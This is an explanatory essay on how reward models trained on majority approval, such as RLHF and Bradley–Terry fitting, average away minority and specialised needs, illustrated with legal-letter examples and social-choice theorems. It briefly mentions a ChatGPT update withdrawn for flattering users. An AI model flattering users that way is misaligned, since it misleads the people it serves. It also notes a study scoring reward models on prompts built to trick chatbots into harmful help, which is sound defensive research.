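# How language models tuned to average user approval fail specialised tasks unnoticed

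## How user approval shapes a language model

Companies that build the language models behind chat assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini adjust those models partly according to which answers people prefer. A habit that pleases most people can then harm the few who need something else. Suppose most people who ask for a letter want it short and friendly, because they are thanking a colleague or complaining to a shop. A few need a letter that meets legal requirements, such as a notice that has no effect unless it contains a particular statement. A model rewarded in training for matching the majority's taste will tend to write the short, friendly version for everyone. The people who needed a legal notice like the letter and send it. They find out weeks later that the notice was void, or they never connect their lost case with the missing statement, and the company receives no complaint.

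A developer first trains a language model on a very large body of writing to assign probabilities to what might come next. The result can continue a document but does not reliably answer a question. Post-training then turns it into an assistant. The best-known method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People judge answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments as a single score, and further training makes the language model more likely to produce answers that score highly. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2026), in *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives*, trace the method to the fact that people are far better at recognising a good answer than at writing down beforehand what would make one good.

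### From judgments to a score

In the standard procedure, called pairwise comparison, a paid rater sees a prompt with two answers and picks the better one. Conitzer, Freedman and colleagues (2024), in *Social Choice Should Guide AI Alignment in Dealing with Diverse Human Feedback*, report that earlier projects found raters through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk, the freelance marketplace Upwork and contractors such as Scale AI. Raters judge by a stated criterion, such as whether the answer is "helpful". They do not use the answer themselves, for example by sending a letter the model drafted, and the procedure includes no later report on whether it worked.

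Users also judge answers by pressing the thumbs-up or thumbs-down button. They have an advantage over paid raters because they needed the answer themselves. But they rate a single answer with no alternative beside it, and only some users choose to rate, so the ratings don't show whether unrated answers were good. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company's account of a ChatGPT update that it withdrew within days for flattering users, describes thumbs data as an additional reward signal in that update's training. OpenAI says the signal is often useful, since a thumbs-down usually means that something went wrong.

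The comparisons then serve to fit a reward model, a function $r(x,y)$ that gives each answer $y$ to a prompt $x$ one number. The usual link between these numbers and people's choices is the Bradley–Terry model, which makes the chance that a person prefers answer $y$ to answer $y'$ depend on the difference between the two scores:

$$P(y \succ y') = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,y) - r(x,y'))}}$$

Suppose a user asks for a letter to a landlord, and the reward model gives a friendly note a score of 1.5 and a formal letter a score of 0.5. The difference is 1, so the formula gives $1/(1+e^{-1}) \approx 0.73$, a prediction that 73 raters in 100 would pick the friendly note. When an actual rater chooses, the loss is minus the logarithm of the probability the model had given to that choice. If the rater picks the friendly note, the loss is 0.31 and the fitting procedure makes a small correction that widens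 the gap between the scores. If the rater picks the formal letter, the loss is 1.31 and a correction about 2.7 times as strong narrows the gap. Over many raters, the corrections balance when the predicted share equals the real one. If nine raters in ten prefer the friendly note, that happens at a gap of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores. Adding 5 to both changes nothing, so no point on the scale separates a valid letter from a void one. When both letters lack the legally required statement, the rater still picks one, and that letter's score still goes up.

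The formula also has no term for the person choosing. Conitzer and colleagues observe that RLHF methods assume everyone's choices reflect one true reward function, apart from noise. The tenth rater picked the formal letter because she once lost a deposit over an informal one, but these methods treat her choice as a noisy measurement of what the other nine like. Under ideal conditions, the fitted scores rank three or more candidate answers exactly as the Borda count does, a voting rule that orders options by how often people prefer them to a randomly drawn alternative.

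### From a score to a model

The last step adjusts the language model itself, which the literature calls the policy and writes as $\pi$: a probability distribution over answers to each prompt. Halpern and colleagues give the classical objective as

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{x}\Big[\,\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \tfrac{1}{\beta}\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{base}}\big)\Big]$$

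The first term is the average score of the answers that the policy produces. The second is a penalty for moving away from $\pi_{\text{base}}$, the model as it stood before this step. KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average, over the new model's answers, of the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one. It is zero when the two models are identical and grows as they become more different. Developers include the penalty because the raters judged only a sparse sample of answers, and a reward model's scores are less reliable for text unlike anything in that sample. The number $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty.

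If training reached the exact optimum, the new probability of each answer would be its old probability multiplied by $e^{\beta r(x,y)}$, then rescaled so that the probabilities add up to one. In the landlord letter example, suppose the starting model produces the friendly note 60% of the time and the formal letter 40% of the time, and the friendly note scores 2.2 higher because nine in ten raters preferred it. At $\beta = 1$, the formal letter, which one rater in ten preferred, falls to about 7% of answers. At $\beta = 3$, it falls to about 0.09%, or roughly one request in 1,100.

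Real training stops short of that optimum and chooses among far more than two letters, so the figures only illustrate the mechanism, though the direction of the effect is general. Halpern and colleagues warn that when $\beta$ is large, even a small gap between two scores can shift a great deal of probability, so errors that look minor in the reward model grow during policy training. Direct preference optimisation, a popular shortcut, fits the language model to the same raters' choices without a separate reward model.

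### The mix of signals in 2026

Human preference is now one of several sources of reward, and for some tasks it is probably not the main one. The earliest addition was feedback from another AI model. In Constitutional AI, which researchers at Anthropic introduced in 2022, people write a list of principles (the constitution) and a language model replaces the human rater. As Conitzer and colleagues describe the process, a model first revises its own answers using principles drawn from the list, and the revised answers become training examples. Then a feedback model receives a prompt, some principles and two answers labelled A and B, and the probability it gives to each label becomes a data point for the reward model.

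For some kinds of work, experts write rubrics, lists of what a good answer must contain, and a language model grades answers against them. Developers can do without opinion where a program can check the result, such as by running a proof through a proof checker or code through its tests. The model card of NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3.5 Lightning 30B A3B*, a small language model, describes reinforcement learning across mathematics, code, science, instruction following and multi-step use of software tools. Much of this work can be checked automatically.

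Letters gain less from these additions than mathematics does, because no test suite can check a letter to a landlord. A rubric could include the statement that the law requires, but only if somebody had written a rubric for that kind of letter in that jurisdiction. An AI judge with general principles about helpfulness may apply the legal rule, or it may score the friendlier letter higher, much as a human rater would. Approval is therefore likely to keep more of its influence over everyday writing than over mathematics or code.

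AI laboratories' publications confirm that approval still plays a part in training, but do not show how large a part. The European Union's AI Act requires providers of general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using the form that accompanies the European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists preference data among the material used for reinforcement learning. According to the summary, Anthropic may also train on chats that users report through thumbs and feedback buttons, but it does not specify whether the thumb itself becomes a reward or the chat only becomes training text. Anthropic's system card (a report on a model's training and testing) for a later model, which comes in two configurations called Claude Fable 5.1 and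 Claude Mythos 5.1, states that crowd workers help improve Anthropic's models through "preference selection", among other tasks. It also states that post-training aims to produce behaviour in line with the values in Claude's constitution.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) also lists human-preference data, alongside reinforcement learning on problem-solving and theorem-proving data. The company includes reinforcement learning "from human and critic feedback" among its measures against risk but does not explain what the critic is. Google's *Public Summary of Training Content for General-Purpose AI models* (2026), which covers the family from Gemini 3 Pro to Gemini 3.5 Flash, lists human-preference data too and names users' chats with the Gemini apps as a source of training data.

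It is harder to tell how OpenAI uses approval data. OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026) states that the company may train on people's interactions with ChatGPT and with Codex, its coding agent, and that it worked with experienced professionals to create data that represent real knowledge work. The summary does not mention comparisons or thumbs ratings, or explain whether the professionals wrote model answers, grading criteria or both. The evidence that OpenAI has used thumbs ratings as a reward comes from the company's 2025 account. According to that account, OpenAI also gave a candidate model to a small number of users before a launch and looked at their thumbs ratings, their preferences in side-by-side comparisons and their patterns of use. Approval can therefore determine which model the public gets even if it played little part in training.

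None of these documents gives the weight of each reward signal, though OpenAI itself wrote that the set of signals and their relative weighting shape the behaviour that training produces. It also wrote that the newer signals had weakened a "primary reward signal", which it did not identify. The European form would not bring out these details even from a willing company, because it covers where data came from and not how much each reward counts. Companies also give little detail when they fill it in. AIAL's *GPAI Training Transparency*, a research project that had found 80 of these summaries and graded 64, gave GPT-6 Astra a C+ for transparency and a D+ for usefulness, Gemini 3 Pro a C+ and a C, and Claude Opus 5 a C and a D+. Outsiders can establish that Anthropic and Google have continued to collect preferences, but only the companies could say whether those preferences decide how a model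 writes a letter or just slightly adjust a style set mostly by principles and rubrics.

### Three meanings of "minority"

The people who get the wrong letter are a minority, but the word can mean three things here, and each has a different cause.

A specialised need can be one that only a minority of people have. For example, two tenants may type the same request for a letter about a deposit, but one wants a friendly reminder and the other wants the first step in a legal claim. A reward model that receives only the prompt and answer cannot tell the tenants apart, so it gives an answer the same score for both. This happens because the training data do not explain why users disagree.

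A minority use case can also be a rare kind of task, whoever requests it and however ordinary their tastes. One example is a request for a formal notice under a named statute. The prompt contains enough information for the model to respond differently, but few such prompts appear in training. The training objective is an average over prompts, so a kind of request that makes up one prompt in a thousand contributes about a thousandth of it. Habits learned from the other 999 can carry over, and training does little to correct them.

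The minority can also mean the few people able to notice an error. If a letter lacks a required statement, a housing lawyer would see the gap, but most tenants would not. Here the tenants' judgment itself is wrong, because they prefer or accept the defective letter without knowing that the statement is required. They would judge the letter differently if they knew.

These groups overlap but are not the same. The housing lawyer who asks for a statutory notice has a rare task and can notice the error. A parent who asks about the dose of a common painkiller has an ordinary task and ordinary wishes, but may be unable to spot a wrong figure. Halpern and colleagues write that a preference model must generalise in three directions: from the answers that raters judged to new answers, from curated prompts to new prompts, and from the sampled raters to the wider population. New prompts correspond to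 the minority of tasks, and the wider population to the minority of people. Their list does not cover the inability to notice errors, because a reward model could generalise perfectly in all three directions and still reproduce a judgment that the rater was not qualified to make.

Omissions are also harder for non-specialists to notice than commissions. A commission is wrong content, such as a false deadline in a legal letter, and an omission is necessary content left out, such as a missing deadline. A careful reader without legal training can look up the false deadline because it is on the page. To notice that a deadline is missing, the reader must already know that such a letter needs one or compare the letter with an outside list.

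Since the causes differ, the remedies may have to differ too. Knowing more about the person who asks could help the two tenants with the identical request. More training examples of statutory notices, or separate tests on them, could help with the rare task. Neither remedy is sure to help where raters cannot see the fault. Even with ten times as many raters, from every country and profession, a company could still train on a comparison in which both letters lacked the required statement and the rater did not know it.

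## How one reward model averages users who disagree

When two tenants type the same request but want different letters, the reward model combines their conflicting choices into one score for each letter. *Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) shows that combining choices this way can favour an answer that leaves users worse off on average.

### Hidden context

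They define hidden context as any information that affects a person's judgment of an answer but does not reach the reward model. In their formal version, an answer $y$ has a utility $u(y,z)$, which is a number for how much the answer is worth to the person judging it, and $z$ stands for the hidden context. The training data do not include $z$. They include only the share of judgments that favoured one answer over another:

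$$P(y \succ y') = \Pr_z\big[\,u(y,z) > u(y',z)\,\big]$$

A tie counts as half a win for each answer. The most obvious hidden context $z$ is the rater's identity, but $z$ can also be the instructions raters were given, if a company pools ratings collected under different instructions. It can be something the rater knows and the model does not, such as the date, or a single rater's wavering from one day to the next. Siththaranjan and colleagues conclude that developers nearly always learn preferences with some context hidden.

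The main illustration is a hypothetical chatbot that helps high-school students apply to college. The company asks its customers which answers they find helpful, including whether they want information about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. Most customers come from richer families and prefer other content, so training makes the chatbot mention the grant less often. Most students gain slightly from the tidier answers, but poorer students lose information they rely on to see how they could afford college. Every student correctly judges what is useful to them, and the poorer students say so in their feedback, but there are too few of them to change the outcome.

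### The Borda theorem

To state exactly how the fitted scores follow the Borda count, fix one prompt and let $D$ be the pool of candidate answers from which the company draws its comparisons. The Borda count of an answer is then

$$\mathrm{Borda}(y) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[P(y \succ y')\big]$$

According to the theorem, Bradley–Terry reward learning gives $y$ a higher score than $y'$ exactly when $y$ has the higher Borda count. Halpern and colleagues trace the underlying identity to Ernst Zermelo's 1929 work on tournament rankings and give a short proof.

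Write $\sigma(t) = 1/(1+e^{-t})$ for the logistic function in the Bradley–Terry formula. At the scores that minimise the loss, nudging any single score up or down brings no improvement. Setting the derivative of the loss with respect to $r(y)$ to zero gives

$$\mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}\big[\sigma(r(y) - r(y'))\big] = \mathrm{Borda}(y)$$

This means each answer's predicted average win rate equals its real one. Define $f(t) = \mathbb{E}_{y' \sim D}[\sigma(t - r(y'))]$, which is the same function for every answer and is strictly increasing in $t$. Since $f(r(y)) = \mathrm{Borda}(y)$ for every answer, an answer with a higher Borda count always has a higher score, which completes the proof.

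The Borda winner can differ from the answer that does the most good, even when majorities agree with average utility on every pair. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove this with three answers and a population that splits into groups of 60%, 30% and 10%:

| Answer | Utility to 60% | Utility to 30% | Utility to 10% | Average utility | Borda count |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 0 | 0 | 6.0 | 0.57 |
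| B | 3 | 3 | 1 | 2.8 | 0.60 |
| C | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2.0 | 0.33 |

A beats both B and C with 60% of the vote, and its average utility is more than twice B's. B still gets the highest score because it beats C with 90% of the vote. If the company removed C from the pool, A would score higher than B. *Jackpot! Alignment as a Maximal Lottery* (Maura-Rivero, Lanctot and colleagues, 2025) objects to RLHF because it can pass over an answer that a majority prefers to every rival, and because an irrelevant extra option can change the order of the others. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) cites a more favourable result by Xiao and colleagues, in which RLHF respects majorities if a single rater labels each comparison, though the recorded majority for each pair is then just that rater's choice.

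This dependence on the pool matters for language models because a model generates the candidates. Halpern and colleagues point out that generated answers cluster around a few styles, so the pool may hold a dozen near-copies of one letter and only one of another. The scores then partly reflect how many copies of each letter the company happened to sample.

The theorem assumes idealised conditions, including unlimited comparisons, so that the data match the true shares. It also assumes that each answer's score can be set independently. A real reward model is a neural network that ties together the scores of many answers and prompts, which can make it misrank a pair on which everybody agrees. Both answers in a comparison must be drawn independently from the same pool. The best-fitting scores must also be finite, which can fail if some answer never loses, although a small penalty on large scores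 fixes that. When Siththaranjan and colleagues fitted a utility function to simulated comparisons, it closely matched the Borda count and differed from average utility. For a commercial reward model, the theorem is better evidence of the direction of the error than of its size.

### A short letter and a complete one

In a made-up example, 90% of users prefer a short letter to a complete one by 1 unit of utility for the same prompt. The other 10% need the complete letter and prefer it by 12 units. On average, the complete letter is better by $0.1 \times 12 - 0.9 \times 1 = 0.3$ units.

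Suppose each rater chooses with some noise, following a Bradley–Terry model of their own utilities. A rater from the 90% picks the short letter with probability $\sigma(1) \approx 0.731$, and a rater from the 10% almost never does. The share of comparisons that favour the short letter is therefore

$$0.9\,\sigma(1) + 0.1\,\sigma(-12) \approx 0.658$$

The reward model fits this share with a score gap of $\ln(0.658/0.342) \approx 0.654$ in favour of the short letter. If the starting policy writes each letter half the time, a tilt strength of $\beta = 5$ multiplies the odds of the short letter by $e^{5 \times 0.654} \approx 26$, so the trained model writes it about 96% of the time. If the score gap had equalled the true difference in average utility, the same training would have produced the complete letter 82% of the time.

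The single fitted share describes the minority far worse than the majority. It is 7 percentage points from how the 90% choose and 66 points from how the 10% choose. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2024) prove in *Personalized Language Modeling from Personalized Human Feedback* that this holds in general, and that the error for the minority grows as the majority gets larger. If the majority here were 99% of users, the fit would be less than 1 point off for them and 72 points off for the rest.

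With stakes of 1 and 12, the complete letter has the higher average utility once more than about 8% of users need it, but it wins most comparisons only once about 32% do. When the minority falls between those two figures, as it does at 10%, training pushes the model towards the worse letter.

The outcome also depends on how noisily people choose. If every rater reliably picks the letter they prefer, however slight the preference, the short letter wins 90% of comparisons. With noisy choices, the minority's preference can win when the majority barely cares. Suppose the 90% prefer the short letter by only 0.1 units and the 10% prefer the complete one by 5. The majority then chooses almost at random, while the minority almost always picks the complete letter, which wins about 53% of comparisons overall.

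| Majority's and minority's stakes | How people choose | Average utility favours | Comparisons favouring the short letter | Short letters after training ($\beta = 5$) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 12 | noisily | complete, by 0.30 | 66% | 96% |
| 1 and 12 | without noise | complete, by 0.30 | 90% | over 99.9% |
| 0.1 and 5 | noisily | complete, by 0.41 | 47% | 37% |
| 0.1 and 5 | without noise | complete, by 0.41 | 90% | over 99.9% |

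It is unclear which rows come closest to real ratings of letters. Length and tone are easy to see, so a rater with a mild preference for brevity may pick the short letter quite consistently, in which case the noise-free rows would be closer. The example also assumes, optimistically, that the 10% notice what the short letter lacks. If they judged it on style like everyone else, it would win 73% of comparisons instead of 66%.

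### Why comparisons lose intensity

A person who needs the complete letter can cast only one vote for it. If the difference in utility is 5 units, a noisy chooser picks the letter 99.3% of the time, and at 12 units practically always. Raising the difference to 1,200 units would add almost nothing to the letter's share of wins. For the 90%, the differences are small and fall on the steep part of the logistic curve, where a little more utility wins noticeably more votes. If the curve were a straight line, the average vote would track the average difference in utility, and the problem would disappear.

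When people choose without noise, even this partial information about how strongly they prefer an answer is lost. Siththaranjan and colleagues show that an answer's Borda count then equals its average percentile rank, where each person contributes the share of candidates they like less, with ties counting half. A valid legal notice gets the same top rank from a person whether they value it slightly more or far more than the next-best letter.

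Even unlimited data of the same kind would not help. In their proof, Siththaranjan and colleagues describe two populations choosing between two answers. In one population, half the people gain 3 units from the second answer and half lose 1, so it helps on average. In the other, half gain 1 and half lose 3, so it does harm on average. Both populations split 50–50, so a method that learns only from these choices must produce the same output for both and will be wrong about one of them.

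Slightly richer data could help. Halpern and colleagues report that two comparisons from the same person, instead of one, can be enough to recover the mix of preferences in a population if those preferences have a suitable structure. The time a rater takes to decide can also indicate how strongly they feel.

Common practice often discards information instead. Halpern and colleagues note that many prominent projects ask several raters about the same pair and keep only the majority's verdict. In the letter example, a panel of three would favour the short letter 73% of the time instead of 66%, and a very large panel would favour it every time. The data would then look unanimous, even though a third of the individual judgments favoured the other letter.

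Fitting a reward model to majority verdicts replaces the Borda count with the Copeland rule, which ranks answers by how many head-to-head majority contests they win. This is sometimes an improvement. In the table above, Copeland picks A, the answer with the highest average utility. But it does not protect a minority with a lot at stake, because a narrow majority counts the same as an overwhelming one.

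### How much average utility can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) bound the average utility lost when a model is trained on the preferences of users who disagree. They assume that every utility lies between 0 and 1 and that a person prefers $y$ to $y'$ with probability $\sigma(\eta(u(y) - u(y')))$, where a larger $\eta$ means more decisive choices. The distortion of a training method is the worst-case ratio of the best achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. A distortion of 2 means that, in the worst case, users get half the average utility they could have had.

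The letter example is mild by this measure. If each group gets nothing from the letter it likes less, the short letter is worth 0.9 units on average and the complete one 1.2, so a model that always wrote the short letter would have a ratio of 1.33. Rescaling the utilities to run from 0 to 1 gives $\eta$ = 12, and at that value the ratio can reach 6 with any training method.

The proof uses a small minority with intense preferences. Suppose 1% of users gain 12 units from the complete letter and nothing from any other. The remaining 99% gain about 0.02 units from any of a large number of short letters and nothing from the complete one. These figures balance so that raters split 50–50 on every pair. The complete letter is worth six times as much on average, but it looks exactly like the others in the data, so any method can only guess which one it is. With one comparison per person, no method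 can therefore guarantee a distortion below

$$\frac{\eta}{2} \cdot \frac{1+e^{-\eta}}{1-e^{-\eta}}$$

which is close to $\eta/2$ when $\eta$ is large. Nash learning from human feedback, which drops the single score and looks for a policy that no other policy beats in head-to-head comparisons, attains this limit exactly. RLHF does worse:

| Method | Distortion when the policy can move freely | Distortion when it must stay near the starting model |
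|---|---|---|
| Best possible with one comparison per person | about $\eta/2$ | about $\eta/2$ |
| Nash learning | about $\eta/2$ | about $\eta/2$ |
| RLHF | at least about $\eta$, at most of order $\eta^2$ | can grow exponentially with $\eta$, or without limit for some ways of pairing answers |

Gölz and colleagues suggest that a realistic value for $\eta$ is about 4.6, which means a person picks the worst possible answer over the best possible one 1% of the time. At that value, the guarantee for Nash learning is about 2.34, so users get at least 43% of the best achievable average. When the policy can move freely, the upper limit for RLHF is the square of 2.34, about 5.5, which guarantees users only 18% of that average.

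The exponential result comes from a different failure, in which RLHF serves a tiny minority at the majority's expense. Suppose there are three possible letters: an excellent one that the starting model almost never writes, a passable one that gives most people a little value, and an odd one that only a few people want. Most comparisons are between the excellent letter and one of the other two, which nearly always loses. The odd letter scores higher than the passable one because the few people who want it make it win slightly more often. Training cannot move the policy far enough to produce the excellent letter regularly, so it puts almost all the probability on the odd one.

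That construction requires raters to see a very different mix of answers from what the starting model writes. If the comparisons came from the starting model, as they well might, the exponential result would not apply, and Gölz and colleagues leave open how bad RLHF could then be. Halpern and colleagues cite a 2026 follow-up by Oko and colleagues with the subtitle *RLHF Is a Decent Utilitarian Aligner*, so the worst cases may not be typical. All these figures are worst cases over imaginable populations, not measurements of what users of a real chatbot lose.

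### The case for averaging

The Borda count has merits. Halpern and colleagues say it tends to select a compromise that no group strongly dislikes and to mark down answers that divide people. Such a compromise may exist for letters. Suppose the pool gains a third letter that is friendly and contains the required legal statement. The 90% like it almost as much as the short letter (0.9 units against 1), and the 10% like it almost as much as the complete one (11 units against 12). With noisy choices, this letter beats the short one with 53% of the vote and the complete one with 67%, so it gets the highest score. It also has by far the highest average utility.

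This result requires the compromise letter to be in the pool and people's choices to be noisy. Without noise, the 90% would all vote for the short letter over the compromise, and the short letter would win again. Critics of Borda usually say that it rewards bland answers over distinctive ones, a criticism Halpern and colleagues also report.

Reward learning tracks average utility when disagreement affects every answer in the same way. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that the fitted scores rank answers by average utility if each answer's departures from its average are independent and follow the same well-behaved distribution. Ordinary wavering among raters could meet this condition. The letters do not meet it, because opinions about them split between two groups with very different stakes. Li and colleagues also accept that assuming a single shared preference may be reasonable for matters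 such as factuality and safety.

Siththaranjan and colleagues warn that catering to the people with the most extreme preferences "could be quite dangerous". Giving more weight to strong feelings would also encourage people to exaggerate them, although people can game Borda too. In the three-answer example, A would win if slightly more than one in six of its supporters falsely reported that they preferred C to B.

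No rule for combining preferences escapes every objection. Majority preferences can form a cycle, with A beating B, B beating C and C beating A, so that any choice overrides some majority. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* cites a proof that, under certain assumptions, such a cycle becomes almost certain as the number of raters grows. Developers can still choose which objections to accept. *Differential Voting* (An, Nakshbandi and Du, 2026) constructs alternative loss functions whose ideal solutions match other classical voting rules. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (An and Du, 2026) observes that preference training has often implemented the Borda rule even where its designers meant to stay neutral.

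Better voting rules cannot remove the conflict between users. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, 2026) gives the simplest case, in which half the users get 1 unit from the first answer and nothing from the second, and the other half get the reverse. Any policy that treats all users alike delivers an average of 0.5, however it mixes the two answers, while a policy that can tell the groups apart delivers 1 by giving each group the answer it prefers.

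The optimal guarantee for Nash learning also covers only the average over all users, not each group. Brodkey and colleagues designed a method that takes group membership as an input and matches the optimal bound for every listed group at once. They tested it on people's ratings of four coffees, with one simulated comparison per person. The worst-served group had an average distortion of 1.08, against 1.28 under Nash learning. Coffee drinkers who disagree about four options are a much easier case than users with unusual legal needs, but the result shows that treating everyone alike can serve some groups worse, even under the rule with the best overall guarantee.

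### Detecting disagreement in the data

A developer who keeps a single reward model can at least find out where it is averaging over a conflict. The method that Siththaranjan and colleagues propose, distributional preference learning, replaces each answer's single score with a range of possible scores. In one version, the model outputs a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $s$ for each answer, and it predicts that $y$ beats $y'$ with probability

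$$\Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu(y) - \mu(y')}{\sqrt{s(y)^2 + s(y')^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. A second version assigns probabilities to ten fixed score levels. In both, the spread is meant to represent disagreement that would remain however much data the company collected. The method also yields a summary figure, $r^2$, for the share of the variation in scores that the answers themselves account for. The remainder is the share due to hidden context.

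They tested the method on HH-RLHF, a public dataset from Anthropic in which raters judged some pairs of answers by helpfulness and others by harmlessness. They trained versions of Llama 2 7B, a small language model from Meta, as reward models, without labels showing which standard applied to each pair. In the mean-and-deviation version, $r^2$ was 0.89 for a model trained only on helpfulness judgments, 0.77 for one trained only on harmlessness judgments and 0.53 for one trained on both. In the second version, the figures were 0.63, 0.53 and 0.41. In both versions, $r^2$ was clearly lowest when the two standards were mixed, so the mixing could be detected without labels.

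The researchers then used the spread to make the scores more cautious. They took prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful help and counted how often each reward model scored the harmful answer above a safe one. An ordinary reward model trained on the combined data did so 25% of the time. Learning a range did not help by itself, since ranking answers by the mean of their range raised the rate to 31% and 32% in the two versions. Ranking them by the bottom 1% of the range lowered it to 20% and 13%, while accuracy at picking the more helpful answer to harmless prompts fell only from 68% to 66%.

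Such caution is less certain to help the people who need a complete letter. The method still learns only from comparisons, so it can detect that people disagree but can't reliably measure how much each side has at stake. The cautious score would favour the complete letter only if the model assigned the wide spread of scores to the short one. Since 90% of users prefer the short letter, the model might instead assign the wide spread to the complete one.

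The researchers also had to stop the prompts from revealing which standard applied. In the original dataset, most prompts in the harmlessness part were attempts to provoke harmful behaviour, so reward models learned to use the prompt to select the standard for scoring answers. Siththaranjan and colleagues therefore used GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model, to relabel a random half of the data by the opposite standard. The experiment thus shows that the method can detect a strong conflict that its designers built in. As in the original dataset, if the wording of a request for a letter reveals which kind the user needs, a single reward model can learn to score the two kinds of request differently, without averaging the users' preferences.

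## How habits learned from common requests reach rare tasks

The reward model uses the same parameters for every prompt, so what it learns from common requests also changes its scores on rare ones. Much of what it learns concerns length, tone and familiar phrasing, because these are easy to detect and predict approval fairly well. If it has learned to favour short, friendly letters, it can also favour that style when the prompt makes clear that the user needs a statutory notice, because developers have few comparisons on such notices.

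### Few comparisons on rare tasks

The public dataset MultiPref, which *BA-DPO* (2026) uses to study biases that raters share, has 10,461 comparisons once ties are removed. If one request in a thousand asked for a statutory notice, about ten of these comparisons would involve such a notice, and those ten would have to cover every type of notice in every jurisdiction. A commercial dataset of a million comparisons would have about a thousand examples, which is still few when each statute can require a different statement.

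Data cleaning can further reduce the number of specialised examples. In *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge*, Bao, Huang and colleagues (2026) object that alignment datasets filter out examples on which raters disagree. This could easily remove a specialised letter if one rater knows the legal rule and the others judge the style. Bao and colleagues also argue that average scores give too little weight to rare but severe failures in fields such as law. In a pilot, they tested four models on 91 prompts that involved conflicting aims, contested values or missing information. Only 13.7% of the 364 answers fully dealt with the difficulty, for example by asking for the missing facts. Since the prompts were designed to expose such failures, this figure is not an estimate of how common they are in ordinary use.

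When the data contain nothing like a particular notice, the reward model scores it using only parameters fitted to other requests. This is usually a benefit. Raters' dislike of spelling mistakes in emails should count against spelling mistakes in notices too, and without shared parameters a reward model could not score a new prompt at all. But shared parameters also carry over preferences that are wrong for notices.

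### How a fitted score can overrule every rater

Shared parameters can even make a reward model rank two answers against the unanimous view of its raters. In a made-up example, the reward model detects two features of a letter and adds them up with fixed weights:

$$r = \theta_1 \times \text{warmth} + \theta_2 \times \text{legal detail}$$

For 70% of raters, each point of warmth is worth 1 unit of utility and each point of legal detail is worth 2. The other 30% like plain letters and lose 1 unit for each point of either. In half of the comparisons on common requests, the two letters differ by one point of warmth, and in the other half by one point of legal detail. If raters always pick the letter they prefer, the warmer letter wins 70% of the first group and the more detailed letter wins 70% of the second. The best fit gives both features the same weight, $\ln(0.7/0.3) \approx 0.85$, because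 the votes do not show that the majority cares twice as much about legal detail.

A rare request can then be answered with either a friendly note or a formal notice that has 3 points less warmth and 2 points more legal detail. The majority gains $2 \times 2 - 3 = 1$ unit from the notice, and the minority gains $3 - 2 = 1$. Every rater prefers the notice, but the reward model scores it $0.85 \times (2 - 3) = -0.85$ relative to the note and predicts that only 30% of raters would choose it.

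Adding comparisons on the rare request corrects the error slowly:

| Share of training comparisons that offer the rare choice | Predicted share of raters who prefer the notice | Actual share |
|---|---|---|
| none | 30% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 32% | 100% |
| 1% | 46% | 100% |
| 5% | 72% | 100% |

The notice scores higher only once the rare choice makes up about 1.4% of the data. A correct setting of the weights exists even below that share, since either group's own weights would put the notice first. The fitting procedure does not produce it, because it would predict the far more numerous common votes less well.

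Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2024), in *Axioms for AI Alignment from Human Feedback*, proved that such failures are possible for any reward model that is a weighted sum of fixed features, whether developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry loss or any of a broad class of similar losses. The failures do not require scarce data, since for some sets of answers and raters the fitted scores reverse a unanimous preference even when every rater ranks every answer and every pair counts equally. This cannot happen when each answer can have its own independent score, because the Borda count always respects unanimity. Ge and colleagues also show that training on majority verdicts does not solve the problem, because any rule that relies only on majorities can fail in the same way when its output must be a weighted sum. Nasipuri, Ray Chowdhury and Roy (2026), in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in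 Alignment*, found an incorrect value in the published proof but note that correcting it leaves the result intact.

Hollender and Kraiczy (2026), in *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, explain the failure by comparing the size of the weights to a finite budget. Where raters disagree, any large gap between two scores greatly increases the loss, because it badly mispredicts the raters who preferred the lower-scored answer. This keeps the weights small, and the fit uses the budget on comparisons that are frequent or involve large differences between answers. A rare comparison has little influence on the weights, even if everyone agrees about it.

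Hollender and Kraiczy prove that unanimity can still fail when the reward function is made more flexible by using a polynomial of any fixed degree, or a neural network with suitably limited parameters and one hidden layer of any fixed width of at least two units. Their examples need only two features and three raters, but the number of answers grows with the function's flexibility. The example for a polynomial of degree 10 uses 112 answers. The one for a network with 1,000 hidden units uses about 1.5 billion, although a smaller example may exist.

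These theorems show that the failure can occur but not how often it does. Commercial reward models are much larger networks, and developers often train the features as well as the weights. Hollender and Kraiczy also acknowledge that large groups of raters seldom agree unanimously. Partly for that reason, they apply the result to a short list of written principles and treat each principle as a voter.

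Their positive result is that, for weighted sums and under some further assumptions, unanimity holds if the comparisons cover all directions of difference between answers evenly and the differences are of equal size. Real requests are far less even than this, but a developer can make the comparisons more even by collecting some on rare tasks, as in the last row of the table above.

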